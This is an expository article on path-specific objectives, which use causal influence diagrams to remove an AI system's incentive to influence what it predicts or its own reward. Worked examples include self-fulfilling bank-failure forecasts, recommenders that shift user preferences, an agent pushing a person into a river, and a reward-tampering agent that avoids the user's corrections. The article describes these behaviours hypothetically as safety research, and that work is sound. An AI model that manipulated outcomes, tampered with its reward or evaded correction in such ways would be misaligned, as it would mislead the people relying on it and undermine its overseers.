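# Path-specific objectives: removing a predictor's incentive to influence what it predicts

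## Predictors that change what they predict, and the diagrams used to analyse them

A path-specific objective scores an AI system on only some of the effects of its output. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives for systems that can raise their score by influencing something their designers don't want them to influence, such as a user's tastes or the market a system is supposed to forecast. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) stated the idea in its general form. The idea applies to many kinds of system, but the problem is easiest to see in a predictor, which outputs a forecast or an answer and is scored by comparing that output with what happens. Some forecasts change what they predict. For example, a forecast of a share price can change the price because traders read it.

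### A question-answering system and its diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analyse a system whose only goal is to answer queries correctly. Such a system seems safer than one that acts in the world over a long period, since it affects the world only through its answers and its builders can leave out long-term goals. But its answers can change what they predict. If someone asks it for the price of a stock one week ahead, anyone who learns the answer will take it into account when trading, and the price will move. An answer that would have been right if nobody had heard it may then be wrong. A prediction can also make itself come true, as when a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt as a result.

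In the bankruptcy case, suppose the company fails with probability 0.3 if the system forecasts survival and 0.9 if it forecasts bankruptcy. A forecast of survival is then right 70% of the time, and a forecast of bankruptcy 90% of the time. A system rewarded only for accuracy does best by forecasting bankruptcy, even though the company would probably have survived if the system had forecast survival. The system needs no long-term plan to do this, and nobody could fault the forecast on accuracy alone.

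A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph for laying out situations of this kind. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. What separates it from an ordinary causal graph is that it marks out decision nodes, which the system sets, and utility nodes, whose expected sum the system tries to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an information link: the system observes that variable before it decides. For the question-answering system, the diagram has four nodes (query, answer, world state and reward), with the answer as the decision and the reward as the utility. Its arrows are these:

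| Arrow | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| query → answer | The system sees the query before it answers. |
| answer → world state | People read the answer and act on it. |
| query → reward | The query settles which fact the answer has to match. |
| answer → reward | A different answer matches the same fact better or worse. |
| world state → reward | A different fact matches the same answer better or worse. |

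The answer affects the reward along two paths. The designers intended the direct arrow, along which the reward increases when the answer better matches a fixed world state. The other path passes through the world state, so the reward also increases when the answer changes the world to match it better. Ordinary training for accuracy does not distinguish between the two paths because both lead to the same reward.

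*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a CID to model a system that receives a weather report and answers questions about it. Measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed feed into both the answer and the utility. Sunshine, which nobody measures, influences the measurements but has no arrow into the utility, because the developers cannot check answers about it. The paper is about whether training can make such a system report its beliefs honestly. In its diagram, the answer does not affect the weather, so the only route from answer to utility is the direct one. If the questions were about a share price and readers traded on the answers, there would be a second route, from the answer through the price to the utility.

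### Interventions and potential responses

Working out how much one variable changes another, or what would have happened had the system answered differently, requires a structural causal model as well as the diagram's arrows. The model gives each variable a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and from its own background chance factor. The chance factors are independent of one another and contain all the randomness, so fixing them determines the value of every variable.

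Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the machinery with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online (L) affects attendance (A), and both affect test performance (T). With invented numbers, let L be 1 if the lecture is online and 0 if not, let ε be the number of students who happen to be ill, and let

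$$A = 80 - 30L - \varepsilon, \qquad T = 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}A + 5L.$$

Say ten students are ill and the lecture is not online. Attendance is 70 and the test score is 75.

An intervention, written do(L = l), sets a variable to a value by replacing the mechanism that normally determines it. Here the lecturer's deliberation no longer determines L, which is set to l, while the functions for A and T stay the same. The potential response $A_l$ ("A under l") is the value attendance would take under that intervention with all the chance factors unchanged, so the same ten students are ill. If l means "online", $A_l$ is 40 and $T_l$ is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65, so putting the lecture online lowers T by ten points.

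A nested potential response, which path-specific objectives use, separates that loss into its parts. $T_{A_l}$ is the test score that would result if attendance took the value it would have had with the lecture online, while the lecture in fact stayed offline. Attendance is then 40, the five points for online access are missing, and the score is 60. Lower attendance therefore takes away 15 points, and online access itself gives 5 back. No actual lecture would combine an online lecture's attendance with an offline lecture's teaching. The quantity is still well defined, because the model has a function for each variable and those functions can take inputs from different hypothetical situations.

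### The instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues describe a decision-maker by taking a structural causal model, adding utility nodes and leaving the decision node's function unspecified. A policy supplies that function, which is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for turning what the system observes into a decision. An optimal policy has the highest expected total utility.

With these pieces they can state what it means for a system to have an incentive to influence some variable X as a means to utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some set of observations o that can occur with positive probability, and some alternative decision d, for which the following holds, with U standing for total utility:

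$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid o, \pi^*\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o, \pi^*\,].$$

Carey and colleagues wrote "control incentive", while Farquhar and colleagues use the longer name. The left-hand side is the utility the system expects when it follows its optimal policy. On the right-hand side, the system still makes its optimal decision and everything responds to it as usual except X, which takes the value it would have had under d. In a post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the system two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The system has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

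In the bankruptcy example, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimal answer is "bankruptcy", with an expected reward of 0.9. Now suppose d is "survival" and the company's fate is what it would have been under that answer, so it fails with probability 0.3. The answer being scored is still "bankruptcy", so the expected reward is now 0.3. The two sides of the formula differ by 0.6, so two thirds of the original expected reward depends on how the forecast affects the company.

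The definition requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy, because if even one optimal policy gained nothing through X, the system could reach the top score without using X. The difference can be in either direction, so the definition also covers a variable through which the best decision loses some utility but more than makes up for it elsewhere. This is slightly broader than the everyday idea of using something as a means, but that hardly matters for the predictor, which gains utility through its effect on the world state.

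Computing these expectations takes a full model, with functions and probabilities, which nobody has for a stock market. Carey and colleagues prove that the graph alone is enough for a weaker conclusion. A CID with a single decision is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

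Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of zero or more arrows, so X may also sit at the end of the path.

The first half of the proof covers graphs with no path from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, and replacing X by $X_d$ changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. For the other half, Carey and colleagues take any graph that contains a path from the decision through X to the utility and construct a model in which the incentive exists. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

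In the question-answering diagram, the world state satisfies the criterion because it lies on the path answer → world state → reward. The reward satisfies it trivially, as the end of the path. The query does not, since no arrow leads from the answer back to it. In the weather diagram of Friedl and colleagues, the measurements also fail the criterion, because they come before the answer and the system's output cannot affect them.

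### How far the criterion reaches

The graphical criterion tests whether an incentive is possible. If the path is missing, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive, but if the path is present, only some choices do. For example, if the readers of the bankruptcy forecast ignore it, so that the company fails with probability 0.3 whatever the system answers, the same diagram still applies but the system has no incentive to influence the world state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical criteria overestimate incentives in this way. They doubt that it matters much, because almost all probability distributions on a causal graph show the statistical dependence that the graph permits, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives. Even so, the criterion doesn't measure the size of an incentive, since the diagram contains the same path whether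 the gain from influencing the world state is 0.6 or 0.001.

The definition also assumes optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. A predictor that has not learned any link between its forecasts and later bankruptcies will not exploit that link, even if the diagram permits it. Carey and colleagues assume the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Everitt and colleagues call perfect rationality almost always unrealistic but defend it as a limit that increasingly capable systems approach. On that reading, the analysis is most useful as a warning about what a training setup rewards, and it predicts behaviour more accurately as the system gets better at finding what is rewarded.

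The analysis also depends on drawing the diagram correctly. A designer who forgets that people read the answers will leave out the arrow from answer to world state and wrongly conclude that the predictor has no incentive to influence the world. The criterion also covers only one decision at a time, while a deployed predictor answers many queries, each in a world that its earlier answers helped to shape. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss two ways of extending the analysis to such cases. One is to hold the policies behind all the other decisions fixed, which is doubtful when those policies would in fact adapt. The other is to treat a whole multi-step policy as one decision, which works only when there is a single agent and does not show which decision an incentive belongs to. They also give a case in which the single-decision analysis misses something. In an actor-critic system, a common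 design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, which estimates the actual reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the environment, although it does not meet the single-decision definition of having an incentive to do so.

Finally, a system can influence a variable X without having an incentive to do so, when the influence is a side effect rather than a means to its objective. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for a tendency to influence a variable whether or not the influence serves the objective.

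### The earlier notion of an intervention incentive

The 2019 analysis of the question-answering system used a different concept, the intervention incentive. Everitt and colleagues said that a system has an intervention incentive on a variable X when its highest attainable expected utility would increase if it could also choose how X behaves. The graphical criterion requires a directed path from X to a utility node, after removing information links that are of no use to the decision, but does not require a path from the decision to X. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program therefore always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it cannot bring that about. The old definition also gives the question-answering system an incentive on its query, because the system would score better if it could pick easy queries, even though the query is already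 settled by the time it answers. Everitt and colleagues noted that, if the model is taken literally, a system cannot influence a variable that its decisions do not affect, and they interpreted an intervention incentive as a possible instrumental goal only for variables downstream of a decision. The newer definition includes that restriction.

Both definitions give the same result for the world state in the original diagram, but they differ once someone tries to fix the problem. Everitt and colleagues considered a counterfactual oracle, in which nobody reads the answers that earn reward. For those answers, the arrow from answer to world state is gone, but the arrow from world state to reward remains. Under the old definition, the system therefore still has an incentive to influence the world state but can't act on it, while under the new definition it has no such incentive, because no path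 runs from the answer through the world state to the reward. Removing either arrow is enough to break that path. A path-specific objective removes the first arrow only in the calculation of the score, so people can still read the answers.

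## How a path-specific objective is built

Removing an arrow only when calculating a score requires an exact definition of the effect an output has along some paths while the other paths stay open. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined this effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), using medical treatment and hiring discrimination as his main examples. Farquhar and colleagues applied Pearl's definition to the effect of a system's decision on its utility, and had the system maximise that effect.

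### Pearl's path-specific effect

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering a version without the headache and wants to know whether it would still be effective. A trial in which everyone takes the same dose of aspirin can't settle this, because patients also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug, and in different amounts. The useful comparison gives each patient the drug together with whatever aspirin that patient would have taken without it. With x for taking the drug, x\* for not taking it, Z for aspirin and Y for recovery, the effect is

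$$Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}.$$

Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. Its first term is a nested potential response, like the lecture example's test score for an offline lecture with an online lecture's attendance.

Using the natural value of aspirin instead of a fixed dose can change whether a drug has a direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. An experimenter who fixed the aspirin at some positive dose would find that the drug works.

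Another of Pearl's examples resembles the predictor's case. A firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. Similarly, the designer of a predictor wants to keep the effect that a forecast would have without its readers' reaction.

Both cases have a single intermediate variable. Pearl's general definition covers any set of paths from X to Y, and the calculation goes like this:

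1. Mark the arrows along which the effect may travel. The marked arrows form an edge-subgraph, which Pearl calls g.
2. For each variable, sort its parents into permitted ones, whose arrow into the variable is in g, and cut ones, whose arrow is not.
3. Work out the value of every variable under the reference value x\*, given the background chance factors.
4. Set X to x and recompute the other variables from causes to effects, with the same chance factors. Each function receives the new values of its permitted parents and the step 3 values of its cut parents.
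5. Subtract the value of Y under x\* from the new value of Y.

In symbols, step 4 replaces the function $f_i$ of each variable by

$$f_i^*(pa_i, \varepsilon) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; \varepsilon\big),$$

where $pa_i(g)$ are the permitted parents, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the values of the cut parents under x\*, and ε stands for the chance factors. The path-specific effect is the total effect of x on Y in this modified model.

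Pearl illustrates the definition with a graph in which X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. The aim is to isolate the path X → Z → W → Y. Holding Z or W constant is no use, because both have to change for the effect to get through. With invented functions and no chance factors, let

$$z = 2x, \qquad w = z + 3x, \qquad y = z\,w,$$

and let X change from 1 to 2. Under the reference value, z is 2, w is 5 and y is 10. If everything responds to the change, z is 4, w is 10 and y is 40, so the total effect is 30. For the path-specific effect, w receives the new z but the old x, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Then y receives the old z and the new w, which gives 2 × 7 = 14. The effect along the chosen path is 4.

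This calculation uses Z = 4 when computing W and Z = 2 when computing Y. No intervention that sets Z to a single number can reproduce this, which is why Pearl describes the method as switching paths rather than fixing variables.

### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues consider a system that acts repeatedly in an environment whose state has two parts. The delicate state, Z, consists of variables that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a user's political beliefs. The other part is the robust state. Both parts can affect the reward, and each can affect the other at the next time step.

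Total utility in such an environment depends on later actions as well as the current one. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by fixing a policy π for all later actions, namely the one the system currently expects to follow. Each later action node then has a function like any other variable, and only the current action remains open. Their path-specific objective for an action a therefore depends on three choices: the edge-subgraph G′ of permitted arrows, the future policy π, and a default action $\bar a$ to serve as the reference value. For given chance factors ε, the objective is

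$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) \;=\; SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}},$$

where SE is Pearl's path-specific effect, here of the action on total utility $\mathcal{U}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}$ is the model with these choices filled in. The system picks the action with the highest expected value of this quantity.

Nobody has to run the five steps in full every time, because Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective has a much simpler form when the aim is to protect the delicate state. They cut every arrow into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state, starting at the current time step. Their Proposition 1 then has two parts. The cut diagram permits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, and the objective equals

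$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to a constant. This is the utility that would result if the system took action a and followed π afterwards, while the delicate state took the values it would have had under the default action.

The first part follows from the graphical criterion, since after the cut no path leads from the action to any later delicate state. The designer also has to cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. Cutting only the direct arrows from actions would leave the path action → robust state → delicate state → reward, so a recommender could still gain by building a habit of daily use that later changed the user's tastes.

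The second part follows from tracing the values through the cut diagram one time step at a time. The delicate state at the next step depends on the current state, which the action can no longer change, and on the action, which the cut replaces with the default, so it takes its default value. One step later, it depends on its own previous value, which is the default, and on the robust state and the next action. The designer has cut the arrows from those two, so default values enter there as well, and the delicate state again takes its default value. The same reasoning applies at each step up to the last. All other variables keep their original functions and receive the default values of the delicate state wherever it is one of their parents. Pearl's definition also subtracts the utility under the default action, but that utility is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect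 which one is best.

The test that defines an instrumental control incentive has the same kind of quantity on one side. Farquhar and colleagues set the alternative decision in that test to the default and use the resulting quantity as the objective.

The argument about incentives also applies when other paths are cut. *MONA* (2025) uses the graphical criterion to analyse a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. Because this method removes the paths to later rewards, the system has no control incentive on any later state, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it can have one on all of them.

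### An example with several steps

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a system trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the system there late, for a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person blocks it. The system can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person and then takes the short path, for a total of 10.

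The person's position is the delicate state. If the default is to leave the person alone, the position stays "on the path" throughout the calculation. The short path then earns nothing, even if the system pushes the person, because the push doesn't change the position used in the calculation, so the system takes the long path and earns 1.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty for pushing people into rivers would have produced the same behaviour, but say that their method is meant for cases in which nobody can write down such a penalty. Their system also responds to the person's position when it did not choose that position. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the system takes the short path, because the person is already there when it makes its next decision and would be there under the default action too. The same happens if the system pushes the person by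 accident, which Farquhar and colleagues considered by letting it take a random action 10% of the time.

The future policy matters in this example. Suppose π were a policy of pushing the person at the next step and then taking the short path. The default run would include that push, so the person would be in the river two steps from now whatever the system did now. Waiting would score 10 and the long path only 1. The current action would still have no influence on the delicate state within the calculation, as Proposition 1 guarantees, but the system would be relying on harm it expected to do later. The designer can avoid this problem by computing the delicate state under a trusted policy for every future step, the option Farquhar and colleagues consider most principled. Whatever substitute values the designer uses, they must not depend on the actual action, even indirectly, because that would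 restore the causal path the objective is meant to remove.

### Keeping the chance factors the same

The idea of scoring an action while ignoring one of its channels is older than the 2022 paper. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a proposal by Chris Olah for a single decision. Let A be the action, B the channel to ignore and C the outcome. In Taylor's formula, B responds to an action drawn from one distribution, d, while C responds to that B and to a separate action drawn from the distribution d′ under evaluation:

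$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(C)\,], \qquad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)), \quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)),$$

with A drawn from d and A′ from d′. This already has the shape of a path-specific objective with d as the default. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to many time steps and to a delicate state that interacts with the rest of the environment.

Taylor also proposed a version for policies, but a comment under the post shows how it can fail. A system sees a fair coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it isn't, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But Taylor's formula samples the button press from its overall distribution, regardless of how the coin landed, so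 the expected value is always α/2 for a paperclip and β/2 for a staple. If α is larger than β, the system makes a paperclip every time.

Pearl's definition avoids this because the chance factors are the same in the default run as in the run being evaluated. If the coin has landed heads, someone presses the button in the default run too, and the system makes a paperclip. A predictor can therefore still use evidence about the world. A forecaster who sees that a bank has lost most of its deposits should forecast failure with more confidence, since the deposits would be missing whether or not anyone read the forecast. The objective excludes only the forecast's own effect on the bank.

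### The objective for a predictor

For a predictor that gives a single answer, most of this machinery falls away. There are no later actions, so there is no future policy to fix. Let p be the forecast, Y the outcome, S(p, Y) the score and $\bar p$ the default output. Ordinary training uses S(p, Y), where Y is the outcome that follows the publication of p. The path-specific objective uses

$$S(p,\, Y_{\bar p}).$$

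The forecast still enters the score directly, so a more accurate forecast of $Y_{\bar p}$ scores better. But the forecast can no longer affect the score by changing the outcome, because $Y_{\bar p}$ is the same for every $p$. Apart from a constant, this objective is Pearl's natural direct effect of the forecast on the score.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same arrangement for a counterfactual oracle, whose default is that nobody reads the answer. Its diagram is a twin network, in which the world state appears twice. The answer affects the actual world state but not the counterfactual one, and the reward has an incoming arrow from the counterfactual state but not the actual one. Neither state lies on a path from answer to reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on either.

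The twin network works for other systems too. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) use one for a content recommender. The network includes the hypothetical preferences a user would have after seeing safe content, and the recommender's reward is the approval its actual content would get from a user with those preferences. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, summarizes the construction as substituting a baseline decision wherever the system should ignore the effect of its actual one.

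### A bank that may fail

Consider a bank that fails with probability 0.1 if the predictor publishes nothing. If the predictor publishes a failure probability of p, some depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability

$$q = 0.1 + 0.85p.$$

The loss (lower is better) is the squared error of the forecast p, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives.

Under ordinary training the expected loss is

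$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; 0.1 + 0.65p - 0.7p^2.$$

This curve rises from 0.1 at p = 0 to a peak of about 0.25 near p = 0.46, then falls to 0.05 at p = 1. The best forecast is therefore that the bank will certainly fail, and once the predictor publishes that forecast, the bank fails 95% of the time.

Rewriting the loss shows where the gain comes from. For any p and q, the expected squared error equals

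$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. An ordinary forecaster can't change the first term because it can't affect q. This predictor can reduce it by forecasting failure, which makes the bank almost certain to fail. One forecast, p = 2/3, is exactly right once people have read it, since 0.1 + 0.85 × 2/3 is also 2/3. But its expected loss is 0.22, more than four times the loss from forecasting certain failure, because the outcome is still very uncertain.

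For the path-specific objective, let the default be to publish nothing. The bank in the calculation then fails with probability 0.1 whatever the forecast, and the expected loss is

$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9p^2 \;=\; 0.09 + (p-0.1)^2.$$

The uncertainty term is now a constant 0.09, so the predictor can only minimise the distance between its forecast and 0.1. The best forecast is therefore p = 0.1.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Ordinary expected loss | Path-specific expected loss |
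| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.158 | 0.090 |
| 2/3 | 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.411 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.050 | 0.900 |

The two scores can differ on a single run. Let the bank's luck be a random number between 0 and 1, with the bank failing whenever the number is below its failure probability. Suppose the number is 0.4. If the predictor publishes p = 1, the failure probability is 0.95, so the bank fails and the ordinary loss is 0. With no forecast, the failure probability is 0.1, so the bank would have survived with the same luck. The path-specific objective compares the forecast of certain failure with that survival, so the loss is 1.

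We can also use the table to split the ordinary gain into two parts. A published forecast of 0 leaves the bank at the 10% failure rate it would have if nobody read the forecast, so it can serve as the starting point. Changing the forecast from 0 to 1 lowers the ordinary expected loss by 0.05. If nobody read the forecast, this change would raise the loss by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. The depositors' reaction then lowers it by 0.85, from 0.90 to 0.05. Ordinary training favors the forecast of certain failure only because depositors act on it.

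### Optimising in one model and acting in another

The predictor chooses its forecast using a model in which nobody reads forecasts, and in that model the best forecast of the bank's failure is 0.1. But people do read the published forecast, and this raises the probability of failure by 0.085, to 0.185, so the forecast is too low. Every path-specific objective makes the system optimise in a modified model but act in the unmodified world.

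Incentive analysis concerns policies that are optimal in a given model. A system trained on a path-specific objective is optimal in the model with the arrows cut, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that its incentives should be analysed using that model's diagram. The original diagram of the bank still contains a path from the forecast through the bank to the ordinary loss. The graphical criterion would flag that path, but the system isn't minimising the ordinary loss.

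Other designs have the same split. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a counterfactual oracle that earns reward only when its answer actually goes unread. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer goes unread only in the "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt find the split in causal indifference, a method for making a system prepare for a shutdown instruction without trying to cause or prevent it. The system plans for worlds with and without the instruction but disregards how its earlier decision affects which one occurs. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective that cuts the arrow from the earlier decision to the instruction.

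The split lowers measured performance. In the ice-cream example, the system earns 1 when it could have earned 10. The bank forecaster's real expected loss is 0.158, about three times the 0.05 it could have had by forecasting certain failure. Farquhar and colleagues do not regard such a low return as a mistake, because they assume from the start that the reward function leaves out some of what the designers care about.

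Under this objective, a published forecast of 10% estimates how often the bank would fail if the predictor said nothing. An auditor who compared many such forecasts with what happened would find that banks with a 10% forecast failed 18.5% of the time, and might conclude that the predictor was badly calibrated. Retraining it on those outcomes would restore the path that the objective had cut. Training it properly requires outcomes under the default, which nobody observes once the forecast is published, so the designer has to simulate or estimate them.

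The objective also doesn't make the bank as safe as it would have been without a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues note that a policy trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. In this example, publishing the forecast adds 8.5 percentage points to the bank's chance of failure, and the predictor has no incentive to cause that increase or to avoid it.

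## What the default output should be

The bank forecaster's answer of 0.1 depends on its designer's choice to treat publishing nothing as the default. If the default is instead to publish some forecast $\bar p$, the bank in the calculation fails with probability $0.1 + 0.85\bar p$, and that number becomes the best forecast.

| Default output | Best forecast | Actual chance of failure after publication |
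| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nothing | 0.1 | 18.5% |
| Publish 0.1 | 0.185 | 25.7% |
| Publish 1 | 0.95 | 90.8% |

The predictor has no incentive to influence the bank in any row, but when the default is "certain failure", it publishes 0.95 and the bank very probably fails.

Pearl's definition works with any reference value, which is fine for a researcher who only wants to measure an effect and can state the reference used. Farquhar and colleagues also optimise the effect, and they note that some defaults then give more useful comparisons than others. The objective has no definite value until the designer picks a default.

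### Two conditions on the substituted value

Farquhar and colleagues write $\bar z$ for the value that the calculation substitutes for the delicate state, and they put two conditions on it. The first is that $\bar z$ must not depend on the current action. This condition is easy to break in practice. For example, a designer might use withdrawals in the hour after publication to estimate what depositors would have done without the forecast, but those withdrawals already include reactions to it.

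The substituted value must also not depend on the system's current policy, or the standard convergence results for the training algorithm won't apply. Those results assume that the problem stays the same while the system learns. If the substitute changes whenever the policy changes, the best response to the current substitute may be a poor response to the next one. Within a single decision, breaking this condition doesn't by itself give the system an incentive to influence what it predicts, but training may cycle or settle on a policy the designer did not expect.

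### Policy baseline, state baseline and fixed state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain $\bar z$. Let $z_t$ be the delicate state at the time of the decision and $s_t$ the robust state. The substituted value n steps later is then:

| Default | Substituted value | What the designer needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | How everything would develop under a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ |
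| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | How the delicate state tends to change naturally |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | The present value of the delicate state |

For the policy baseline, the designer runs the trusted policy forward from the present state. A single step leads from (s, z) to (s′, z′) with probability

$$\sum_{a} \bar\pi(a \mid s, z)\; p(s', z' \mid s, z, a).$$

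Taking n such steps and adding up the probabilities of every route to a given delicate state gives $p_{\bar\pi}$.

Ordinary training fits the same scheme. It uses the values that the delicate state takes under the system's real actions, so nothing is cut.

The policy baseline requires a good simulation of the whole system, including the people in it. It also inherits any bad effects of the trusted policy, as happens when the default is to publish 1.

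The state baseline requires only a rule for how the delicate state changes, not a model of any policy. Suppose the designer's rule is that 2% of banks fail in a year. The best forecast is then 0.02 for every bank, including one that has already lost most of its deposits. The rule can depend on $s_t$, so a designer who thought of deposits could include them.

A fixed state is the simplest choice and suits variables that change slowly. It is useless in the bank example. The bank is open today, so in the calculation it is still open at the end of the year, and the best forecast is always 0.

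All three start from the state at the moment of decision. Research on penalising a system's influence has also used baselines that start earlier, and *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews their problems. One such baseline is the world as it was when someone first switched the system on. A system that has to keep the world close to that state has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. Another is the world in which the system had never acted,

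$$s^b_t = T^t_\varnothing(s_0),$$

where $T_\varnothing$ moves the world forward one step while the system does nothing. If the system has already done something with large effects, this baseline tells it to undo as much as possible, even where undoing causes harm.

A path-specific objective doesn't reward staying close to the default, so it creates neither of these pressures, but an outdated default can still lead to mistakes. If the ice-cream system kept using the person's original position, it would take the long path even after the person had fallen into the river without the system causing it. Updating the default at each decision solves that problem, but the updated default then includes the effects of the system's own past influence. For example, once a recommender has changed a user's tastes as a side effect, $z_t$ contains the changed tastes.

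### Freezing a model of the user or the reward function

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals can be read as choices of default. Two of them use a fixed state.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) consider a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. If emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the recommender can increase its reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender is then still rewarded for choosing posts that suit the user's existing preferences, but not for changing the user's opinions. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would click on if the recommender had not changed them. Training it on clicks from long sessions would teach it how people respond after earlier posts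 have changed them, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

Current-reward-function optimisation freezes the reward function instead. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. With $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at step t, a system deciding at step k maximises

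$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t).$$

An agent that uses its present reward function to score the future states it simulates gains nothing by replacing that function with a more generous one.

In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent visits, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An optimal ordinary agent gets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

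The behavior of an agent with a frozen reward function depends on what it assumes about its later actions. If it expects them to follow whatever reward function it has at the time, it avoids the user, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though all its later actions will serve its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

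The agent that avoids the user exploits the path action → reward function → later action → state → reward. Farquhar and colleagues' full objective closes this path too, because the later actions in their calculation also respond to the default value of the delicate state. All this applies to optimal agents, and Everitt and colleagues derive it from the diagrams rather than from training runs. The result also requires that the reward function not directly affect the rest of the world. Otherwise, a system might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

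Even when freezing works, the agent cannot prepare for corrections that it could foresee, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out.

### The reward people would have given

Counterfactual reward avoids that drawback by using a policy as the baseline. The system maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. A system that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and then collect diamonds.

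Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. A system that is to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope within the next hour can simply write its own. If it's to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, its own message makes no difference. To turn any method ρ of learning a reward function R into one of this kind, they fix a default policy π and set

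$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Here μ is the environment, h runs over the complete histories that could occur in it, and $\eta_\pi$ is the new rule for assigning reward functions. The actual history doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

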